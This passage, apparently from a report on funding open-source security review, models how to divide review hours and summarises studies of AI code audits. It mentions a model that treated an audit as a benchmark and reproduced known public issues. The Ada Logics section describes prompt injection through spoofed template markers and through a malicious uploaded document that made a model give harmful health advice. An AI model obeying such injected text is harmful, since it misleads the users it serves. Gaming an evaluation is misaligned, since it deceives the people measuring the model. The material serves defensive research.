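| 10 hours | No time to search | 1.7 | 4 projects: 2.1 |

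Preparation can also speed up the search. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) models a searcher who divides effort between looking for an object and improving the chance of seeing it. Suppose three hours of preparation double a reviewer's speed, so that the 20 in the detection curve becomes 10. Ten reviews, each with three hours of preparation and seven of searching, then find 5.0 flaws, compared with 4.5 for 25 reviews without preparation. A good harness could easily double a reviewer's speed, and the next reviewer could reuse it.

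Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* similarly divides the cost of automated search into a one-time cost for setting up the fuzzing system, a cost for running it and a cost for each bug that somebody has to handle. Computing time is often cheap compared with expert time, so a fuzzer can keep running long after a human reviewer should have moved to other work.

Preparation costs make the general problem much harder. Richardson listed the cost of switching between regions among the problems that were still "intractable" in 1986. With only 25 projects, however, a funder can calculate the result for each number of reviews, as in the table.

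### Projects of unequal reach

Now suppose preparation is free again but reach falls with rank. The top project has a reach of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on down to 1/25. Iida (1984) studied the equivalent search problem, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes and the reward for finding it depends on the box.

In the best plan, the next minute of review must add the same value on every project that gets any time, and the first minute on a project that gets none must add no more than that. This is the rule of equal marginal value. If it didn't hold, moving a minute from one project to another would raise the total value.

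The value of a little more time on the project at rank k is the slope of its detection curve multiplied by its reach:

(1/k) × (1/20) × exp(−tₖ/20)

Setting this equal to the same number λ for every funded project, and solving for the hours, gives

tₖ = 20 × ln(M/k), where M = 1/(20λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Projects ranked below M get no time, because the formula would give them negative hours. To find M, the funder tries different numbers of projects until the hours add up to 100 and no project has a negative amount. With six projects, the sum is 20 × (6 ln M − ln 720), since 720 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6. Setting this equal to 100 gives M = 6.89, which lies between 6 and 7, so six projects get time.

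| Rank | Reach | Hours | Chance of finding the flaw | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 38.6 | 85% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 24.7 | 71% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 16.6 | 56% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10.9 | 42% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6.4 | 27% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 13% | 0.02 |

The total value is 1.58, more than twice the 0.69 from 25 equal short reviews. Deep reviews of the top two projects give 1.38. The short reviews find the most flaws, but most of those flaws are in projects where they would do less harm.

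Other writers have derived the same rule in different ways. Richardson uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to find the best choice within a fixed budget. Charnes and Cooper (1958), in *The Theory of Search*, treated dividing search effort as a convex programming problem, which lets a computer solve it for many regions at once. Engler's version has the same cutoff, below which a region gets no search effort.

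In this example, the seventh project just misses the cutoff and would start to get review time if the budget rose to about 102 hours. The last of the 25 would get none until the budget passed about 450 hours. Under these assumptions, every hour spent on the twentieth project would do more good on one of the highest-ranked projects, though funders may find it hard to defend leaving most projects unexamined.

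The funder doesn't need to know the final budget in advance. The first 14 hours go to the top project, after which an hour on the second is worth as much as another hour on the first. The funder then divides later hours between those two until an hour on the third is worth as much, and so on. Richardson explains that when returns diminish, spending each instalment as well as possible also produces the best overall plan. This no longer holds if projects need preparation before review, because the funder might spend a small first instalment preparing a project they would not have started with under a larger budget.

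The exact hours given to each project matter less than picking roughly the right number of projects. Dividing the 100 hours equally among the top three or four gives a value of 1.49, or 94% of the best possible. Estimates of reach are imprecise, so a simple split like this is probably good enough.

If each project needed three hours of preparation, the best plan would fund four projects instead of six. It would give them about 41, 27, 19 and 13 hours, including preparation, and achieve 1.48. The equal-value rule divides the search hours once the funder has chosen the projects, but choosing them still requires comparing plans with three, four and five projects.

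### When flaws are harder to find

The number of projects worth reviewing depends heavily on the 20-hour figure. If it were 5 hours, the funder should spread the budget over 22 projects. If it were 100 hours, the funder should review only two, spending about 85 hours on the first and 15 on the second. When flaws take longer to find, reviewing the top projects stays worthwhile for longer, which leaves fewer hours for the rest.

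Projects can also differ in difficulty. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) works through a case with two equally likely locations, one of which is twice as fast to search. Suppose two projects have equal reach, and their characteristic search times are 20 hours for the harder one and 10 for the easier one. The paper's solution then gives the easier project 8 hours of a 10-hour budget, but gives the harder project 62 hours of a 100-hour budget. Review should therefore start with easier projects, but harder ones should get more of the total time once the budget is large enough.

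### When the ranking is wrong

The plan for six projects depends on knowing which six they are. Hong distinguishes the chance of success that a planner calculates from the chance given where the target really is. The plan with the highest calculated chance can have a lower real chance than another plan.

The ranking could wrongly put the most important project seventh, for example if that project is an old media library that leaves few public traces. The six projects that receive hours would then be the second to seventh most important, and the plan's value would fall from 1.58 to 0.95. If the ranking were random, the average value would be 0.45, which is less than the 0.69 that short reviews of all 25 projects achieve regardless of the ranking.

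A funder who is unsure whether a ranking is exactly right or completely worthless should therefore follow it if the chance that it is right exceeds about one in five. Real rankings are partly right, so it might be sensible to spend a few hours on projects that the funder's experts think the ranking has underrated.

Search planners often merge conflicting maps of a target's likely position into one map before planning. Hong's paper shows that making a separate plan from each map and then combining the plans sometimes works better. A funder with conflicting rankings could likewise divide the review hours once by download counts and once by an expert list, then average the two allocations. The choice of method matters less with a large budget, because in Hong's model the chance of finding the target approaches certainty as the search continues.

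### The rising cost of the next flaw

A real project usually has more than one flaw, so a reviewer who finds the first should keep searching. The next will probably take longer to find, because the easiest flaws tend to turn up first.

Böhme and Falk measured this effect with two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional new flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grew exponentially with the number of new flaws. They attribute this to each flaw having its own exponential curve and to enormous differences in the chances of triggering different flaws.

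To show what this means for defenders, they imagine that Google's 25,000 machines no longer find new bugs. Google then runs 100 times as many machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. Under their law, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find up to five more in a month. A deep search by the defender can therefore force an attacker to use far more machines, unless the attacker has a better method.

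Other studies mostly support this pattern of diminishing returns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code fuzzers reached grew roughly logarithmically. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate of discovery instead falls as a power law, quickly at first and then very slowly, so more inventive searchers are still finding flaws after ten years, while simple fuzzers stop after a few months. If so, an exponential curve would make a project look finished too soon.

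*UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges Böhme and Falk's law. In its experiments, well-coordinated fuzzers running in parallel could speed up a search by a larger factor than the increase in machines, even after accounting for coordination overhead. That would reduce the machine time needed for deep automated searches. But some flaws would still be harder to find than others, and those differences make the required machine time rise as a search goes deeper.

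The stopping rule also has a large effect on efficiency. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for deciding which projects should get additional fuzzing sessions. The most efficient strategy used about 92 sessions per vulnerability found, and the least efficient used about 680. The least efficient strategy was also the most likely to succeed when it added sessions, because it often added so many. A team judged only on how often its reviews succeed would therefore have a reason to choose it.

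If each additional flaw takes longer to find, the model can let the number of flaws found grow as ln(1 + t/20). This curve starts at the same rate as the original one but never levels off. With reach falling as 1/rank, the best plan gives the top four projects about 66, 23, 9 and 2 hours. The top project gets far more than its earlier 39 hours because a reviewer who has found one flaw there can still find others. If the reaches are equal, short reviews are still best because each extra hour on a project finds fewer flaws than the last.

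The calculation assumes that each hour of review continues the search from where the previous hour ended. A second reviewer who starts over may mostly find the same easy flaws, or use a different approach and find new ones.

### A release deadline

So far f, the chance of a fix in time, has been 1. Now suppose that 60% of users install updates. Fixing a flaw before a project's release protects everyone, while fixing it afterwards protects only that 60%. Finding a flaw after release is therefore worth 0.6 times as much as finding it before.

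Under the equal-value rule, an unreleased project should get 20 × ln(1/0.6), or about 10, more hours than a released one with the same reach. This difference can also change a ranking. Suppose the third project in the earlier list is awaiting release and the others are already public. Its weight remains 1/3, but the second project's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The third project's share rises from 17 to 25 hours, slightly ahead of the second project's 23.

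The difference could be much larger for flawed model weights. If only 10% of users replaced their downloaded copy, an unreleased model should get 46 more hours of review than a published one with the same reach.

These figures assume that a developer can fix any flaw found before release. If a reviewer finds a backdoor two days before launch, the developer may not have time to retrain the model. Suppose there is a 50% chance of fixing a flaw before release, and otherwise 60% of users get the later update. The value of finding the flaw is then 0.8, and the unreleased project's advantage falls from 10 hours to about 6. If the developer promised to postpone the release when necessary, the project would regain its full advantage.

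The value of 0.6 for a flaw found after release may be too high, because attackers can use the flaw before the update appears. If the budget covers several months, it makes sense to complete the hours allotted to the unreleased project first. The public projects can wait, although their users remain exposed in the meantime.

### An attacker who responds

Nakai (1988) distinguishes searches for targets that stay put or move by a fixed rule from searches for targets that deliberately evade. A sunken submarine stays put, but an attacker might move in response to a change in the search plan. Searching for an evading target calls for game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does.

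Suppose a successful attack on one project would cause a loss of 10, and a successful attack on another would cause a loss of 6. The funder can pay for one review, which would make the chosen project completely safe. If the funder always reviews the more valuable project, an attacker who knows this will attack the other one and cause a loss of 6.

The funder can do better by choosing at random which project to review. If q is the probability of reviewing the first project, attacking it causes an expected loss of 10 × (1 − q), and attacking the second causes 6 × q. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the funder minimizes the loss by making the two equal. This gives q = 10/16, or 0.625, and an expected loss of 3.75, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

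This is a small example of a security game, in which a defender protects several targets with limited resources and an attacker chooses one. In the usual version, as *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (2020) explains, the attacker learns how likely the defender is to protect each target and then chooses the best one to attack. The US Transportation Security Administration tested a system based on such games for possible use at more than 400 airports, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014).

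That paper is about defenders who do not know whether the attacker can observe their policy. In the two-project example, observing the policy gives the attacker no advantage over working it out, because the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) makes the same assumption about gains and losses. This assumption could fail in practice, since a criminal may prefer a target that yields money over one whose failure would harm more people.

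Random choice can be a mistake if the attacker behaves differently. If the attacker picks a target by tossing a coin, the average loss is 3 when the funder always reviews the first project, which is the more valuable one, and 3.75 when the funder randomizes. Randomizing also depends on keeping the result of the draw secret. An attacker who can wait for a published audit report will attack the project that has none. The average loss is then 7.5 if the funder randomizes, compared with 6 if the funder always reviews the first project.

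The figures are the same if one attacker can attack both projects. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) extends the standard game to attackers who can attack several targets. This probably fits software better, because an attacker can run the same program against thousands of servers with little extra effort.

An imperfect review changes the result less. If the review caught 90% of flaws, the best probability of reviewing the first project would rise to 0.65 and the expected loss to 4.1.

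Randomizing helps here because the funder has only one indivisible review. When the funder can divide the 100 hours freely, the plan for six projects already minimizes the largest expected loss an attacker could cause by choosing one target. Under that plan, the expected loss remaining in each funded project, its reach multiplied by the chance that the review missed the flaw, is 0.145. The seventh project gets no review, but its reach is only 0.143, so an attacker who read the whole plan would find no target worth more than 0.145.

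This match depends on every project having the same 20-hour figure and on the curve being exponential, which makes its slope proportional to the chance that the flaw remains. If some projects are harder to search, the plan that prevents the most harm on average can leave one of them attractive to an attacker. A funder who expects a targeted attack should then move hours to the project with the largest remaining loss, even if reviewers find fewer flaws per hour there.

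## Experiments with repeated and cheap reviews

The detection curve describes one reviewer who keeps working on a project. A funder could instead pay several reviewers to examine the same project separately. If each finds what the others missed, a few cheap reviews might replace an expensive one.

Suppose each review has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw and the reviews are independent, so that knowing what one reviewer found doesn't help predict what another will find. The chance that all three reviews will miss a flaw is then 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so on average they find 87.5% of the flaws between them.

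Now suppose that half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, and that a review has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. A single review still finds 50% of the flaws on average. Three reviews find nearly all the easy flaws but only 27% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall. The funder would need 14 reviews to reach 87.5%.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same flaws

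Engineers met this problem when they hoped to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program side by side. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes there.

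Eckhardt and Lee had described this effect mathematically in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller extended their model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). Applied to reviews, the model gives the chance that two reviews of the same kind both miss a randomly chosen flaw:

(1 − p̄)² + Var(p)

Here p̄ is the average chance of finding a flaw, and Var(p) is the variance of that chance across flaws. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the chance that both reviews miss a flaw is 0.25 + 0.16, or 0.41, so two reviews find 59% of the flaws instead of the 75% they would find if they were independent. A variance is never negative, so repeating one kind of review can't do better than independent reviews would.

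Littlewood and Miller's extension covers two different methods, A and B. The chance that both miss is then

(1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) + Cov(p_A, p_B)

The covariance is negative when one method tends to find the flaws that the other misses. Suppose method A finds 90% of the first half of the flaws and 10% of the second half, while method B does the reverse. Each finds 50% alone, but together they find 91%. A funder choosing a second reviewer should therefore look for someone who works differently from the first, even if that person is no better on average.

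### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two reviews of the same project can also indicate how many flaws both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one review finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and they have 10 in common. The second review found half of the first one's flaws, so it presumably found half of all the flaws. That suggests 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the reviews found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 undiscovered.

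The estimate is too low if some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a project has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, and each review again has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Two reviews find about 50 flaws each and have 41 in common, mostly easy ones. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 flaws in total. The reviewers have already found 59 between them, so their work seems almost finished even though 41 flaws remain.

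When reviewers specialize in different flaws, the formula errs the other way and overestimates the number of flaws. With the two complementary methods above, the reviews would have only 9 flaws in common, and the estimate would be 278 instead of 100. A large overlap between similar reviewers is therefore poor evidence that a project is safe.

### Thirty human reviewers

Human reviewers differ a great deal even on a small program. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. None found all the confirmed vulnerabilities. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

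The researchers estimated that a team would need roughly 10 to 15 such reviewers for a good chance of finding every vulnerability. Experience is the most obvious basis for choosing a single good reviewer, but it didn't help much, which is a reason to hire several. The funder then also has to pay someone to check all their false reports.

### Twenty-four audits of one package

AI models make repeated reviews cheap enough to study systematically. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had two models audit the same software package 24 times. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is closed, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is open. Each worked as an agent that could read files and write and run programs.

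The package, git2, lets programs in the Rust language use libgit2, a library written in C for tracking changes to files. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, but it can't check the C code. git2's maintainers must work out the library's rules, such as when it frees a piece of memory, and build them into the package. If they get a rule wrong, a Rust program that looks safe can read freed memory or let two threads change the same data at once.

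The 24 audits cost $87 and produced 838 findings. Many were repeats, leaving 116 distinct flaws. The agents could read git2's public issue tracker, which already described some flaws, including ones that Momeu and Sen had reported earlier. In 15 of the open model's 18 audits, its written reasoning showed that it treated the task as a benchmark, and several audits started by reproducing the listed issues. Because a shared list like this makes reviews less independent, Momeu and Sen measured discovery by the 51 flaws that were not yet public.

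Of those 51 flaws, 15 turned up in only one audit and 14 in at least half of the audits. Momeu and Sen ran three audits with each combination of model and guidance. The last column shows how many findings described one real flaw, did not repeat or exaggerate it, and included test output.

| Model and guidance | Unpublished flaws per audit | Found by any of the three | Found by all three | Cost per audit | Findings meeting the standard |
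|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, none | 15, 19, 28 | 32 | 10 | $9.46 | 51% |
| Closed, full | 12, 18, 16 | 26 | 6 | $10.20 | 81% |
| Open, none | 18, 0, 14 | 23 | 0 | $0.93 | 31% |
| Open, three named goals | 7, 1, 5 | 7 | 1 | $0.47 | 40% |
| Open, list of hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 26 | 6 | $1.44 | 17% |
| Open, triage rules | 2, 7, 9 | 14 | 0 | $0.52 | 78% |
| Open, target number | 30, 30, 22 | 38 | 16 | $3.02 | 35% |
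| Open, full | 14, 20, 18 | 25 | 10 | $2.87 | 74% |

The open model's three audits with a target number can be used to test whether repeated audits find flaws independently. They found 30, 30 and 22 unpublished flaws in git2. Together they found 38 different flaws, 16 of which appeared in all three audits. If git2 had contained only the 51 unpublished flaws that the study found, three independent audits of the same sizes would have found about 46 different flaws, with about 8 appearing in all three. If git2 has more flaws than that, the audits were even further from independent.

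The same audits show that an overlap estimate can be far too low. Two of them had 20 flaws in common on average, and applying the formula to the three pairs together gives an estimated total of 37 flaws. The three audits had already found 38, and the whole study found 51.

### What guidance changed

The target was an instruction that an audit was not finished until the agent had 25 findings. With it, every audit by the open model found more unpublished flaws than any unguided one. No other single piece of guidance had this result. The main effect was apparently to keep the model from stopping early.

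The triage rules required one finding per flaw, with evidence. They made the reports much more usable but did not help the model find more flaws. Giving the model a list of nine common hazards made its audits more consistent, but no better than the best unguided audit. When the model was restricted to three named goals, it tended to find fewer flaws.

The full guidance improved the closed model's reports but did not increase the number of flaws it found. In one extra audit, Momeu and Sen asked the model for at least 60 findings, but it filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes.

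Repeating unguided audits still left some gaps. Rust lets a package offer functions marked "unsafe", whose documentation must explain how to use them safely. None of the six unguided audits found an unpublished flaw in those instructions. When the guidance listed finding such flaws as a goal, both models looked for them but found at most three per audit.

Claude Fable 5.2, acting as a judge, rated only one of the 838 findings false, and a second model rated one more false in a sample. This low rate warrants some caution because both judges came from the company that made the closed model, and no person graded the findings. Agents also reran 33 stored test programs from a random sample, and 31 fully reproduced the reported result. So most of the flaws are probably real, but they are not necessarily dangerous. An attacker can exploit most of them only if a programmer has misused the package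 in a specific way.

### Repeating an audit or making it longer

For a similar price, repeated audits by the cheap open model found more flaws than one audit by the expensive closed model. Three open-model audits with a target cost about $9 and found 38 unpublished flaws between them. One unguided closed-model audit cost about the same and found between 15 and 28. When both models had full guidance, the open-model audits found 25 flaws for about $9, and the closed-model audit found 12 to 18 for about $10.

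The cheap audits with a target also left more findings to check. They produced 190 findings, of which 67 met the standard. An average unguided closed-model audit produced 33, and about half of those met it. An hour of an expert's time could easily cost more than all these audits together.

Momeu and Sen suggest that money is better spent repeating an audit than lengthening it, but say they did not test this. Their figures cast doubt on the suggestion for the open model. Its three unguided audits together cost about $2.80 and found 23 unpublished flaws. Its three audits with a target cost about $3 each on average and found 30, 30 and 22. Each longer audit therefore found about as many flaws as the three shorter ones combined, or more.

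This comparison isn't a proper test either, because the target changed the instructions as well as the length, and one of the unguided audits found nothing new. A proper test would give every audit the same instructions and compare, say, one $9 audit with three $3 audits. The closed model stopped at around $10 whatever its target, so repeating its audits may be the only practical way to spend more on them.

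Neither model did a deep review, meaning one that takes weeks of expert time. The study didn't include a human audit of git2, so it can't show whether any number of cheap AI audits would replace one.

### Audits of sixteen packages

Momeu and Sen then used the lessons from git2 to audit 16 widely used Rust packages, including git2 itself. They confirmed 284 distinct flaws. Of these, 225 could cause memory errors or similar unpredictable behaviour, 36 were inadequate instructions for unsafe functions, and 23 were differences from the behaviour of the underlying library.

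The recorded costs totaled $1,341, with a median of $44 per audit, but spending poorly predicted the number of flaws found. Auditing the package for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, cost $32 and revealed 61 flaws. Two audits of aws-lc-rs, a cryptography package, cost $310 and revealed 26, of which Momeu and Sen considered 19 too minor to report.

The results also give a rough measure of how much the findings overlapped with other people's. Before Momeu and Sen could report the 284 flaws, 26 were already known or fixed in development versions, and other people had independently fixed another 30, for a total of about 20%. The share varied widely by package. Other people had fixed 16 of the 23 flaws in zstd, a compression package, but none in many other packages. A funder could use a small trial like this to see whether a project already gets enough attention.

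Momeu and Sen reported 83 of the remaining flaws. Maintainers had fixed 26 and rejected none by the time the paper appeared. Momeu and Sen also audited the Linux kernel's Rust code and found 15 flaws in under two hours, but they ran this audit only once.

### Choosing where to look

No reviewer can read every line of a large project with equal care. Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, studied how to choose which code to read most closely. They analysed more than 170 past flaws to learn where flaws tend to occur, such as in code that decodes files, and used this to rank the functions in other projects.

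In a test on 108 known vulnerabilities from a separate collection, the ranking did better than choosing functions at random, choosing the most complex functions, or choosing those with the most warnings from automated scanners. Each method could pick the same number of functions.

The researchers then gave an AI agent the ranking and a list of suspicious code patterns. The share of vulnerabilities for which the agent reported a matching or related flaw in the right function rose by 5.3 percentage points. In vulnerable files of 1,500 to 4,999 lines, it rose by 15 percentage points. They ran each test only once, and the git2 audits show how much single runs can differ. Kawakoya and colleagues treat the figures as showing the direction and rough size of the effect.

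If every reviewer follows the same ranking, they will probably miss the same flaws. A team could give the ranking to most of its reviewers and let one choose where to look.

### Using different tools

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared five specialized AI tools, two general coding agents and four traditional scanners on 265 known vulnerabilities. The general agents found the largest share, but different tools found different flaws, so combining tools helped.

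The same study shows that automated review is not necessarily cheap or quick. The most expensive scan of a single project cost $1,247.66, and the slowest took more than three days, though both used older models. The researchers also examined 6,442 warnings from 24 active projects and classed 5,896 of them, about 92%, as false.

Different models can miss the same flaw. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security company Hacktron, reports a test of eight models that used the same search system on a small web application with 15 vulnerabilities that its maintainers had since fixed. One critical flaw let an attacker take over accounts without logging in, and only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. All four open-weight models and two Anthropic models missed it. A funder who ran all four open-weight models and took their agreement as reassurance would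 have missed it too.

The system around the model affected its score too. GPT 5.5 scored 89% in Hacktron's system and 49% in Codex, on a measure that gives serious flaws more weight. Hacktron sells its system and tested only one application, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other projects.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release when it began Project Glasswing. The company said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including flaws in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

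AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability research, disputed that such work needed such a powerful model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, showed eight smaller models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw. All eight found it, including the cheapest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully. Fort concluded that many cheap models searching everywhere could find more flaws than one much stronger model searching only places chosen by guesswork.

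Critics objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. He had selected the right function in advance, and for OpenBSD he had also told the models to consider "wraparound", the arithmetic problem behind the flaw. One reader in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to distinguishing a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan.

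Another reader asked whether the models could recognize the FreeBSD function after its repair. Fort tested six of them three times each, and they reported the repaired flaw as still present in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have passed the original test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker than it looks. Three of the models made the mistake in all three runs, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that a finding is real.

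Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. None gave a fully correct answer. When given only the relevant function, the models did considerably better than Semgrep's headline suggests. All three leading commercial models correctly described the kind of flaw in FreeBSD in all eight runs, although none gave every detail.

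The whole-file results also show that repeating a review can be useless. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function every time, though usually as a secondary concern. On the FreeBSD file, Opus pointed to the right function seven times and Qwen once. One run of each model would have been much more useful than two runs of either, as Littlewood and Miller's model predicts for methods with different strengths.

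### Scanning without being told where to look

AISLE replied by building a simple scanner that examines every file. According to Fort's *System Over Model*, the scanner has a cheap model summarize each file, search it for flaws, and then recheck its findings over several rounds. Fort ran it on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. That scan, another of OpenBSD, and all his test runs cost less than $100 in total.

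The scan found real bugs that nobody had reported, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one. Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner's own checks, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 more closely. To test whether the scanner could find the known FreeBSD flaw, Fort ran it only on the file that contains the flaw. Most of the six models found it in at least two of three attempts, but it is unclear whether a full scan would have ranked the flaw high enough for anyone to read about it. The test also left out the harder OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

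clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, tried the scanner with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. At first, both seemed to miss it. Google's Gemma had imagined a safety check that the code didn't contain, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had found the flaw but then couldn't decide whether it was real. On repeated runs, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and gpt-oss accepted it 11 times out of 14. Here repetition worked, because the original misses were bad luck.

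But Gemma's first scan had also produced 30 findings that passed the scanner's checks. clearbluejar read them all and found one real defect, which wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 to 5. When clearbluejar added the FreeBSD flaw by hand, this step kept it in all five tests. The computing for all this work cost about $12, so the main burden is reading the results, which a later section covers.

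AISLE was therefore right that cheap models can find some of the flaws Mythos found, including in whole files. It has not shown that they can find the subtle ones, or that a reviewer could pick them out of a full scan. Mythos's success also depended on repetition. Anthropic said it ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

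### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's developers have seen the effects of many people running similar reviews without coordinating. According to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), a comment by one of the people who handle reports to the kernel's private security list, the list went from two or three reports a week to 5 to 10 a day in the two years to March 2026. Most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help. Different people now reported the same bug on a daily basis, which had "never happened before".

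In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report a bug found this way on the same day. No one has published a count of the duplicates, so we can't use them to estimate overlap. They do suggest that having different people run the same tool is much like having one person run it several times.

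The kernel developers also now require people to publicly report bugs found with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. The argument for shorter disclosure deadlines applies here too, since an attacker with the same tool can probably find the same bug. The flaws with the most duplicate reports may therefore be the most urgent to fix, even though finding them again adds nothing.

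Some organizations now try to pool their findings before maintainers receive them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that members of Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, submit the flaws they find to a shared platform. A funder with access to such a pool could check which tools others had already run on a project, then pay for a different kind of review.

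## Records of human audit programmes

Momeu and Sen paid $87 to have AI models audit the same package 24 times. Repeating a human audit that often would cost far too much, so the evidence about human reviewers comes mostly from the records of the programmes that pay them. Ada Logics spent four hours reviewing the code of each of 25 AI projects, while the audits OSTIF arranges usually take weeks. GitHub instead pays maintainers to learn to do security work themselves.

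### Four hours on each of 25 projects

Ada Logics chose its 25 projects for their popularity, GitHub activity and relevance to building AI software. They included Ollama and llama.cpp, which run language models on a user's own computer; LangChain, which connects models to other software; and AutoGPT, an early AI agent. The projects had between about 1,900 and 172,000 GitHub stars. The reviewers did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They reported flaws privately and did not say publicly which project had which flaw.

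Much of the work concerned the developers' practices. Korczynski and Korczynski found that 19 of the 25 projects ran no security-focused static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, and only one ran it on every change. The reviewers also wanted two maintainers who had not written a change to approve it before it was merged. None of the 25 projects did this consistently, and many accepted changes that nobody had reviewed. In addition, 16 projects had no security policy and 20 had vulnerable dependencies. Together, these findings suggest that a funder could improve most of the projects without finding any new flaws.

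Several of the 10 AI-specific vulnerabilities came from applications that paste a user's message into a longer text, using special markers to separate it from the developer's instructions. One application did not remove such markers from the user's message, so a user could type them to make their own words look like the developer's.

In two other flaws, an application downloaded data for training, or for a model to read, without checking that it was the expected data. An attacker who took over the server could replace the data. None of the 25 projects verified downloads with signatures or checksums, which reveal whether someone has altered a file.

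One application answered questions about documents that users uploaded. The reviewers found that a malicious document could make the model give harmful health advice or ignore the other documents. No faulty line of code caused this flaw, and the reviewers found it by thinking about how an attacker would use the application, so a code scanner would probably have missed it. The maintainers could not simply patch it, because the reviewers knew of no mechanism that prevents such attacks.

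### Why the fuzzing result is a different kind of number

Reviewers at Ada Logics wrote fuzzing harnesses for one project and connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs fuzzers continuously. The fuzzing has found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. A modern fuzzer starts with sample inputs, changes them at random and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the program, so its later inputs get further into the code.

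Fuzzers mostly find crashes and memory errors, and no fuzzer of this kind would have found the harmful health advice, so fuzzing one project was not necessarily as productive as reading the code of 25. The reviewers also chose a project in a memory-unsafe language, where fuzzing works best. Fuzzing would probably find fewer serious flaws in a typical Python tool.

The manual count also stopped after four hours per project, whereas the fuzzing count keeps growing. Aniszczyk, Korczynski and Korczynski (2025) report that OSS-Fuzz found about 10 bugs a month throughout 2024 in projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that supports software for running services across many machines. If Ada Logics had published its results six months later, the fuzzing total might have been much higher without any more expert work.

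A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same project for the same number of expert hours. Even without that comparison, finding at least 10 relevant bugs in a single project is a strong result, and a short review of any memory-unsafe project should probably include fuzzing.

### What OSTIF's audits cost

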